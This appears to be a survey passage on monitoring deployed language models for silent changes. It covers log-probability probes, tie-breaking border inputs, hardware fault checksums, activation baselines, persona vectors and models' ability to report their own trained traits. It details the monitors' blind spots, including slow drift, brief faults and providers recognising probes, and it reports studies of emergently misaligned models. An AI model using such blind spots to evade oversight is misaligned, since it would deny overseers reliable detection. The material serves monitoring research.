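A sampled token contains little information about the probabilities behind it. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. A customer who only counts tokens needs about 20,000 answers from before the update and 20,000 from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the service also returns log probabilities, the token's log probability rises by ln(0.51/0.50), or about 0.02, and the only noise comes from serving. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, ten readings before the update and ten after it are enough to reach the same threshold.

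*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* builds a test on this. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens that the service lists. After repeating this N times in each period, it averages the readings for each token and computes

S = (1/n)·Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the baseline, b̄ᵢ is its average today, and n is the number of distinct tokens that appeared in either period. If a reply doesn't list a token that appeared in others, the monitor uses the lowest log probability listed in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher.

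S is never exactly zero, so the monitor uses a permutation test to decide whether its value is unusually large. With N = 10, the monitor repeatedly splits all 20 readings at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S. If nothing has changed, the real split into old and new readings is no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real split does. The monitor counts a p-value below the chosen significance level as a change.

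The test assumes that readings are interchangeable as long as the service has not changed. Ten readings taken within a minute might all come from one server, and ten taken the next day from another. The test could then report a change even though both servers had been in use all along. Spreading the readings over many hours reduces this risk.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which produces 58 altered versions of an open-weight model, ranging from barely changed to ruined. Some are trained for another 1 to 512 steps, some lose between a thousandth and all of their weights, and others have random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the probes with other requests to reproduce serving noise. They compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and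 with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. The costs in the table are for sending each method's prompts once an hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Prompts per round | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

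The difference in cost is far more certain than the difference in AUC between the first two rows, whose AUC intervals overlap. Model Equality Testing scores low partly because many changes in TinyChange are much smaller than those Gao and colleagues tested. At these prices, each test also takes ten hours, because it needs ten new readings collected at one an hour.

Averages hide large differences between kinds of change. When the researchers removed weights, log probability tracking reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024. The benchmark needed the loss of one in 16, and equality testing the loss of half. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of further training that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. At the same very low learning rate, one step of LoRA moved the weights of the smallest of the five models about 3,000 times less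 than one step of ordinary training. It took 256 steps of LoRA to move them about as far as one ordinary step. In practice, people often use a higher learning rate for LoRA, which should make the change easier to detect, but a small LoRA update could still teach a model something that matters to its users.

### What the live monitoring found

The same researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months.

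Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, even though users might expect a service to stay the same when anyone can download the model's weights. These models made up most of the sample, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI and xAI, which served their own proprietary models, had one suspected change in 9.7 years of combined monitoring time, compared with 36 in 33.1 years for the other eight providers.

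No provider confirmed what had happened. The researchers wrote to several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count is therefore based only on statistical evidence, and nobody knows how many changes the monitor missed.

The monitor probably missed many changes, because its alarm rule was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. Every hour, it computed S between the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. It reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. These strict limits make sense for a study that watched so many endpoints without knowing which had actually changed. But an S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have changed by a factor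 of about 2.7 on average. A single step of further training, which the laboratory test detected, would normally change them far less.

Comparing adjacent windows also hides slow changes. If each log probability drifts by r an hour, the averages of the two windows differ by 24r, no matter how long the drift continues. The monitor never raises an alarm if r is below 1/24, so a log probability can drift by almost 1 a day undetected. At that rate, a token's probability could fall from 50% to about 0.05% within a week. A provider that gradually moves traffic to a new version over ten days produces the same effect, since adjacent windows differ by only about a tenth of the full change.

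Sudden changes can go undetected too if they are brief. A fault that lasts six hours affects at most a quarter of the readings in a window, so it has to shift the log probabilities by 4 on average before S reaches 1.0. After a permanent change, S rises for 24 hours, then falls back to its usual level over the next 24, so the monitor can detect the change only from that peak.

Requiring 12 standard deviations makes the rule less sensitive on noisy endpoints. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints had a suspected change. They may have been stable, or their ordinary variation may have been large enough to hide changes. The second explanation is plausible because Ristea and Mavroudis later collected many configuration codes from OpenAI.

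A fixed baseline avoids most of these gaps. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares each new set of answers with one baseline set, adds up the evidence over time, and replaces the baseline only after an alarm. In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model version, reduced precision and different serving software at the next hourly check. A cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to trigger an alarm. Because all the comparisons up to an alarm share one baseline, an unrepresentative baseline set could make an unchanged endpoint look different at every check and eventually cause a false alarm.

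### Inputs on which two tokens tie

Most customers cannot use log probabilities, since fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. The border inputs of Chauvin and colleagues recover much of the lost sensitivity from text alone. On such an input, two tokens are tied for first place, and a slight change to the model breaks the tie. The sensitivity of any input has a formula:

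SNR² = (1/T²)·hᵀJᵀΣJh

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and T is the temperature. The vector h is the direction in which the weights change. The matrix J describes how much each token's score moves when each weight moves, so Jh lists the resulting changes in the scores. Σ is the covariance matrix of the token choice, which depends on the tokens' probabilities. With only two tokens in contention, the formula simplifies to

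SNR² = p(1 − p)·g²/T²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens and g is the rate at which the gap between their scores changes. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so lowering the temperature tenfold makes SNR² a hundred times larger. If one token leads, lowering the temperature also pushes its probability towards 1. The product p(1 − p) then shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T² grows, and SNR² falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition.

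The next table gives the approximate number of answers a customer needs to notice a change that moves the gap between the two scores by 0.1. The calculation assumes that the customer knows the healthy probabilities exactly, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detection.

| Input | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens tied | 2,500 answers | 25 answers |
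| One token 2 points ahead | 5,900 answers | 3 billion answers |

The formula gives the condition for detecting a change in a language model, as the rank condition does for linear systems. A change is invisible on an input if it moves the scores of all competing tokens by the same amount, leaving the gaps between them unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, a change also becomes invisible on any input with a single leading token. Chauvin and colleagues proved that almost every direction of change breaks a tie, so in theory a single border input can reveal nearly any small update.

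Unlike the rank condition, the formula has no term for disturbances. A new graphics processor or a different batch size can also move the gap between two scores, so a border input reacts to those too. Serving noise may also help create border inputs. Exact ties should almost never occur, but Chauvin and colleagues found many, which they attribute to rounding and to variation during serving. If noise decides between two nearly tied tokens at temperature zero, a lasting change in server load could change how often each token is chosen, even though the weights are the same.

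Finding border inputs requires no knowledge of the model. The customer sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints covering 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91. They excluded endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens, averaged over input and output, so the results may not apply to more expensive models. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so its first token could not be observed.

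Their monitor sends each of five border inputs to the model three times. Three answers to a tied input are identical by chance a quarter of the time, so using one input would raise frequent false alarms. All five inputs give identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks. The monitor therefore measures the difference between the old and new frequencies of each answer and averages it over the inputs. On a version of TinyChange with nine models, the monitor reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached only 0.61 at that cost, and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log probability tracking was slightly better and cheaper where it was possible.

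In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average difference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four, which excludes short faults. Eight endpoints changed by this rule, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, though the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. One of the eight changes has a confirmed explanation. The provider, Together AI, had noted in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion.

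### Providers that treat some requests differently

All these tests assume that the service handles probes like other requests. To save money, a provider could send only some traffic to a cheaper model. If it diverts a share s at random, the difference between P and Q is s times what it would be after a complete replacement. The distance that Gao and colleagues use is a squared difference, so it is multiplied by s². Diverting 10% of requests therefore produces 1% of the distance that a complete replacement would.

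*API-TAIL* (2026) handles this case by examining answers one at a time. A legitimate change of settings, such as a different temperature, makes all answers somewhat more or less typical of the model, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that the named model would be very unlikely to write. The method looks for those few and reportedly detects low rates of substitution with few requests.

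A provider could also recognise the probes. Hardly any ordinary user sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for a single token, so the provider could easily send such requests to the old model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that had merely failed to announce an update, but this deterrent depends on the chance of being caught. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler possibility, in which a provider adjusts a new version until its answers to the known probes match the old ones. Sending more of those probes would then not reveal the change.

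Customers can make this harder by keeping their probes secret, replacing them often, and disguising them as normal work. The cheapest tests are the hardest to disguise because they rely on odd prompts and one-token answers. Model Equality Testing costs more but can use prompts from the customer's own tasks, which a provider cannot easily separate from real traffic. Providers can also obstruct cheap probes without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

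Tests of the first token can also miss changes made by an honest provider. For example, a service might shorten its replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. The first token would usually stay the same, so only a test of whole answers would reliably detect the change.

### Changes that may not matter

A highly sensitive test detects many changes that no user would notice. When the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes in the log probability study was probably a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text, because the probabilities stayed the same. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm for one model. A customer can tell from such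 constant alarms that the service is inconsistent, but not when something important has happened.

The size of a statistical difference is only a rough guide to its practical effect. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints and reference models and found that the distance between a pair's answers explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between its scores on a coding benchmark. Some pairs gave very different answers but had similar scores, often because both were nearly always wrong.

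*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* defends this sensitivity by arguing that any systematic change in outputs can affect reproducibility and that providers should disclose it. This is a good argument for researchers, whose published results may depend on small details, but a company that uses a model to sort emails can tolerate much larger changes. To save money, the company could run a cheap probe every hour and repeat an expensive benchmark only after an alarm, as the paper suggests. A change too small for the probe to detect, such as a minor LoRA update, would never trigger the benchmark, so the company would still need to run it occasionally without an alarm.

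A customer can instead count a wider range of behaviour as healthy, as Gao and colleagues did when they accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit weights. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone, such as a different system prompt, could make an endpoint fail their test. *API-TAIL* therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate settings instead of a single reference. Each added setting prevents some false alarms but makes the test less likely to detect real changes that resemble that setting.

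## Monitoring hardware, computation and internal activations

A customer who sends probes to a hosted model sees only its answers. The developer or hosting company can also inspect the processors, the intermediate results and the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the model's layers. These signals can reveal a fault before anyone notices a worse answer, and some point to the faulty machine.

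### Processors that miscalculate

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that hardware produces without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory repairs most flipped bits in storage, but a defective arithmetic circuit produces a number that looks like any other. The problem became widely known in 2021, when Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* described a processor that sometimes calculated a file's size as 0, so a program skipped the file and data went missing. Google engineers reported the same year that they had found a few defective cores per several thousand machines.

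AI accelerators pack more circuits into the same area, and Meta (2025) puts their rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that worried engineers earlier. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language model training at ByteDance (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The monitoring found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that rate, a training job on 10,000 GPUs has an incident about every eight days. Google estimated one every week or two for its Gemini models.

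Many of these faults develop with age. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared about a year after installation. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts did not differ from those of healthy devices.

The loss, the usual measure of progress in training, is a poor guide to such faults. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. When they fine-tuned an existing model instead, most of the faults were harmless, changing the model's answers no more than reordering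 the training data would. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored zero on a reading test.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors at chosen points to see which cause lasting damage. The most persistent damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much weight a model gives each earlier token. These errors barely moved the loss when they occurred. Errors in most other parts of the forward calculation caused larger jumps that faded as training continued, so an alarm on the loss would tend to catch the less harmful faults. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* reports that the damage from real faulty hardware correlates strongly with training stability.

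There is less evidence about faults during serving. Meta warns that one faulty device can give wrong results to thousands of users, but the fault rate it reports covers devices in general. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three open-weight models on 13 tasks. The models were most vulnerable while processing the prompt and producing the first token, on which all later tokens depend. A server may also process a shared system prompt once and reuse the stored result for many requests, so a single flipped bit in that result can affect all of them. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies this case and points out that earlier fault studies did not show which test items were harmed.

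### Periodic self-tests

The simplest check is to give each device a calculation with a known answer. Meta runs such tests during maintenance and covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. It also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and these cover the fleet within days. With maintenance tests alone, a fault that starts at a random time would go undetected for 22 to 30 days on average, even if they caught every fault.

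Hardware tests often miss faults because many faults appear only in certain operations on certain numbers. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU and saw a wrong result once. If each run has a 2% chance of exposing the fault, a tester needs about 114 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it.

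Lei and colleagues also ran the vendor's own diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines with known faults and found two of them. This was a hard sample because all eight machines had passed strict tests before entering service, but faults that pass those tests are the ones a later monitor has to detect.

### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests the calculations the system is actually doing. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and a product has to satisfy a simple relation. Writing a semicolon between rows, take

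A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. There is a second way to get these totals without using C. Add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by the result:

1×11 + 2×15 = 41

3×11 + 4×15 = 93

Suppose a faulty circuit returns 58 instead of 50. The second row of C then adds up to 101, and the residual is 101 − 93 = 8. The same check on columns shows that the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72. Together, the two checks locate the wrong entry and show that it is 8 too high.

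For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the row check needs less than a thousandth as much arithmetic as multiplying them. It misses errors that cancel within a row, and it can't detect an error already present in A or B, since both calculations use the same wrong number.

Rounding causes more trouble in practice because training usually stores numbers in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so the two totals differ even on healthy hardware. Ma and colleagues found that a standard checksum raised false alarms on healthy machines in this format. With 32-bit numbers, it frequently flagged errors on only one of the faulty machines. The errors it missed may have been too small for its threshold or may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. The check also left the processors less busy, which may have made the faults rarer.

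Lei and colleagues remove most of the rounding error by computing the checksum before the results are rounded. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits and round only the final result, so the checksum can use the 32-bit sums. In tests with injected errors, a checksum on the rounded results reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. If the checksum mismatch is unusually large, their system saves the relevant inputs, repeats the calculation when the processor is idle, and reports a fault only if the two results differ.

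They also found a relation specific to attention. The weights that each token gives to other tokens add up to 1, so when training works backwards through the model to calculate adjustments, two tables of gradients must have the same column totals. An error in any of several earlier steps breaks this equality, so one comparison, which takes little compute, checks them all. Beard used the same kind of analytical redundancy for gyroscopes.

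### Redundant computation

Repeating a calculation can check operations that have no convenient checksum, but it normally doubles the computation. The check adds less computation during training, because large jobs already discard many intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. On healthy hardware with a fixed order of operations, the two versions match to the last bit. Lei and colleagues store a short fingerprint of each version and compare the fingerprints. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses the same repetition for duplicate execution with little extra computation.

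Fingerprints detected 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, and checksums and related warnings detected the other six. After the team ran the checksums less often, all the checks together slowed training by 0.86%. Other tests later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that the system didn't cover. Of 21 additional warnings based on unusual checksum differences, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one suspect GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce. These results are stronger evidence than most in this field because the faults occurred naturally in production.

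A server that only answers requests doesn't repeat its calculations in this way, so the second run requires extra computation. Huang and colleagues suggest generating only the first token twice, since an error there does the most damage.

Xia and colleagues use a different kind of redundancy. In much large-scale training, several workers hold the same weights but process different text. At selected layers, the monitor measures how much each worker's activations grow, g, and compares worker r with the others:

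e(r) = g(r) − median of g over the other workers

A faulty worker can't influence its own reference, and gradual changes that affect all workers cancel out. Differences between the texts remain, so the threshold has to allow for them. At the chosen setting, there was one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps, but small faults often went undetected. The researchers injected all the faults in the table themselves.

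| Model | Detected with 10 corrupted values | Detected with 100,000 corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |

Detailed monitoring can make hardware faults harder to detect and slow computation. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy instrumentation to two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the instrumentation altered the timing of the calculations. Checking the result of every operation added 684% to the running time, while checking only the data that processors exchange added 4.3%.

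Repeating a calculation with the same software can't expose a programming error that gives the same wrong result each time; that requires an independent program. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a tool that compares a serving system with a reference implementation known to be correct. On 17 real bugs, the tool found the cause at the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 a case, according to the University of Washington's summary (2026). It also found four bugs that the software's developers had not known about.

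### Verifying answers against reference weights

A checksum can confirm that a processor multiplied correctly, but not that it used the right weights. A server can record a small trace of its work so that a verifier can later check the weights by comparing the trace with a calculation on trusted weights.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the server records the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, in compressed form. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished reply through the reference model in one pass and checks whether the same positions hold nearly the same values.

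For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compression reduces the last-layer activations for 32 tokens from about 262,000 bytes to 258. Each token has 4,096 values of two bytes each in that layer. In the published experiments, the method detected every substituted model, altered prompt and change of precision, with no false alarms, but the designers had selected these changes and most were fairly large. Among earlier methods, SVIP requires training a separate detection model for each model it checks, and zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof, needs far more memory.

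Karvonen and colleagues also designed a version of their token-by-token check that uses activations. It multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of values to a short list, or trace, while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. With these traces, two output tokens were enough to identify a model with 4-bit weights at an AUC above 0.999. The token-based check needed 300 tokens but no extra data from the server. The activation traces were 25% to 75% smaller than those of existing methods.

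A match is good evidence that the server ran something very close to the reference model on that input. The verifier still has to confirm that the user received the same reply and that the harness sent the recorded prompt. Checking only a sample may miss a rare fault. If 1% of requests go to a wrong model, 300 randomly chosen checks miss all of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Like any replay, this check cannot detect faults in the reference weights.

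### Activations as a residual

A developer who has no trusted copy of the model to run can compare activations with a statistical baseline. Kaakai and Raffi's monitoring design allows for probes inside a model, although the monitor they tested at Renault treated the model as a black box. Meta describes recording each neuron's usual range of outputs and checking for outputs outside it. Because this is resource-intensive, Meta suggests doing it for only a sample of requests.

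Checking each neuron separately misses unusual combinations. A common remedy is to record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations on healthy traffic, then measure how far a new set of activations a lies from them:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

This quantity, the squared Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how activations normally vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both equal 2, d² is 4.2, which is not very surprising. If one is 2 and the other is −2, d² is 80, although neither value is unusual by itself. For a layer with 4,096 activations, Σ has 8.4 million distinct entries, and the developer needs more than 4,096 varied examples to invert it, so monitors usually reduce the activations to a smaller number of directions first.

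A large distance from the baseline often means only that users have started asking about something new, because activations vary with a text's topic, language and format. A bank that records its baseline in autumn may see the distance rise when customers start asking about tax forms, even though the model is the same. An update can also change behaviour by slightly shifting activations along a direction in which they already vary widely between topics, so the distance may stay small.

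Using the same prompts before and after an update removes most of this problem. Suppose activations along some direction have a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, and an update shifts them by 0.5 on average. If the developer uses different prompts in the two periods, it needs about 800 from each for the shift to reach two standard errors. If it uses the same prompts both times, and the shift varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, it needs only four. Like any set of probe inputs, these prompts will miss changes that affect only other kinds of prompt.

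### Directions tied to traits

A developer who knows what kind of change to look for can monitor one direction instead of the whole distance. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, a study carried out with Anthropic, derived such directions for traits including malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They used pairs of opposite instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. Subtracting the average activations in replies without the trait from those in replies with it gives a vector v. The score of a new activation a is its length along that vector:

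score = (a · v) / |v|

In two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the score just before the reply began correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait. Much of this correlation came from large differences between kinds of system prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same kind. The method is therefore better suited to detecting blatant changes than subtle ones.

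After fine-tuning, the shift along a trait's vector correlated with the change in that trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Some training sets were meant to produce the traits. Others contained mistakes in subjects such as mathematics or medicine and changed the model's character as a side effect, so they are a somewhat fairer test. But the researchers still chose both the data and the traits in advance, and a monitor of three trait vectors could easily miss a change in a fourth trait.

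A model's character can also shift during a conversation while its weights stay fixed. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activations of three open-weight models as they played 275 different characters. The activations varied most along a direction running from characters like the usual helpful assistant to ones very unlike it. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code but drifted away when users sought emotional support or pressed them about their own nature.

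This drift changes the state x, not the rules f and g, so restarting the conversation would undo it. A developer can rule out this drift as the cause of a shift by measuring the same direction on a fixed opening prompt.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A developer who keeps the old weights can run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations, without choosing in advance which trait to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with models that other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact. They averaged the differences over the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this average to the model's activations made the model produce text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified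 the purpose of the fine-tuning far better than agents that could only question the model.

The traces may have been strong partly because these models were so artificial. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, and real updates usually train on much more varied material. Before relying on the method, a developer would need to test it on past production updates, including some with unintended side effects.

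Subtracting the old version's activations from the new version's also makes sense only if the new version was derived from the old one. Two separately trained models can represent the same idea in unrelated directions, so the difference between their activations has no clear meaning. A developer who replaces a model altogether has to record a new activation baseline and, in the meantime, compare the two models by their answers.

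## Whether a system can notice its own change

In self-monitoring, a system compares its behaviour with a model it holds of itself. Probe inputs and activation baselines rely on an outside observer, which a robot far from its engineers or an agent that works alone for days may not have. It would help if these systems could report their own changes.

### A robot that inferred its own damage

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University showed in 2006 that a simple machine can do this. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its software started without knowing how the limbs were connected, and worked as follows:

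1. The robot makes a random movement and records the tilt.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that might explain the recordings so far.
3. The program looks for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most, and the robot makes that movement.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the robot has made 16 movements.
5. The program uses the most accurate self-model to find a way of walking in simulation, and the robot walks that way.
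6. If the sensor readings stop matching the self-model, or a signal from outside reports damage, the program returns to step 2 and starts from its best self-model so far.

When the robot lost the lower part of one leg, its self-model no longer matched the tilt readings. The program varied the sizes of the simulated limbs until it found a body with one short leg. It then found a new gait for that body, and the robot moved forward again.

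Step 3 addresses the problem of the parked vehicle, whose dragging brake no monitor can detect. Suppose one candidate has a full-length right leg and another has a short one. While the robot stands on its other legs, both candidates predict the same tilt. If it leans on the right leg, one might predict 2 degrees and the other 15. In 30 runs of each method, movements chosen to make the predictions differ led to the correct body structure more often than random movements did.

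The damage was also easier to handle because the tilt sensors and the computer still worked. If a tilt sensor had instead begun to read 5 degrees too high, the program would have looked for a body that explained the false readings, because after damage it could change only the limb sizes in its self-model. It could have replaced a correct self-model with a wrong one.

### When a fault affects the check as well

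A self-check subtracts a prediction from an observation. If a fault shifts the observation by a and the prediction by b, the residual is

r = a − b

A broken leg changes what the sensors record but not the stored self-model, so b is zero and the residual shows the full effect. If the fault is in a part that helps produce both numbers, a and b can be equal, in which case the residual is zero however large the fault is.

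A clock that loses a minute a day can't detect the error from its own log. If it logs a line each time its hands complete an hour, and counts the lines each time its dial completes a day, it will always count 24, because the slow movement delays the log and the dial equally. After 30 days the clock is half an hour slow, but the log still shows no error. Comparing the clock with a radio time signal would have revealed the error on the first day.

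A passed self-check is less informative the more the checker shares with what it checks. Suppose one system in ten has a fault, and a self-check never raises a false alarm, catches 95% of faults outside the shared parts, and misses all faults inside them. If there are no shared parts, a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 0.6%. If half of all faults are in shared parts, a pass lowers it only to 5.5%, and if all of them are, it stays at 10%. A mismatch between the system's behaviour and its self-model still shows that at least one of them is wrong.

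Engineers respond by making the check independent. Under guidance for aircraft software, a single failure must not both cause a hazard and disable the monitor that protects against it. A second copy of the same part often isn't independent enough. Cherry & Associates describe a test flight on which an aircraft's stall recovery system pushed the nose down just after take-off. The system had two channels, each with its own switch to sense the position of the wing slats, but both switches had the same installation error.

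Dissimilar redundancy uses two different designs for the same job, so that one mistake is less likely to affect both. Many airliners compare the outputs of two flight computers with different software. But both programs usually implement the same written requirements, so a mistake in the requirements can still go unnoticed.

The same weights produce a language model's behaviour, its estimate of how it normally behaves, and its judgement of whether the two match.

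### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

To monitor itself for silent changes, a language model would have to report its current traits, such as a habit of writing insecure code. It would also have to detect that a trait differs from its earlier behaviour and recognise that the difference is a fault rather than an intended update. Most experiments on language models test only whether a model can report its current traits.

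In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and found that the models could often describe it afterwards. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three main set-ups on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer gambles to safe rewards, one to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word. They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The answers matched the training every time for risk, 85% of the time for code, and 56% to 66% of the time for the word game.

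These models may not have inspected themselves in any deep sense. Adding a single fixed vector to the activations of an untrained copy produced nearly the same scores. A push towards risk could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk". The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, which is evidence against a general ability in these models to observe themselves.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations. Further training on correct answers or secure code partly reversed the harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round of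 training, then fell to 0.19 after the second.

Each version rated only itself, and no model compared two versions, so the rise and fall in self-ratings, visible only in the researchers' records, don't show a model noticing its own change. The self-ratings also recovered before the behavior did. In the trivia experiment, the second round of training reduced measured harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43, while the self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Most of the remaining harm was in the two smaller models, which an operator relying on self-ratings would have declared repaired.

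Self-reports are much less accurate about ordinary behaviour that nobody has deliberately trained in. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations from six developers to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. In one test, the models had to predict how often they would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

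| What the model received | Correlation between its predictions and its behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |

Models thus predicted their own behaviour at least as well when the question wasn't about them. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly reflect a general theory of AI assistants, biased in the speaker's favour. Such a theory would be little help in detecting a silent change, since a model could keep giving the same generic description after its behaviour had changed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of only 0.12 between how verbose models called themselves and how many words they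 wrote.

The contrast with the fine-tuning experiments probably comes from the size and simplicity of the trained traits. But a model can fail to report even a strong trained habit. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Training raised the share of dishes without any of the five from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients the model would avoid, its answers included fewer of the five than before training, with the average falling from 0.48 to 0.16 or less.

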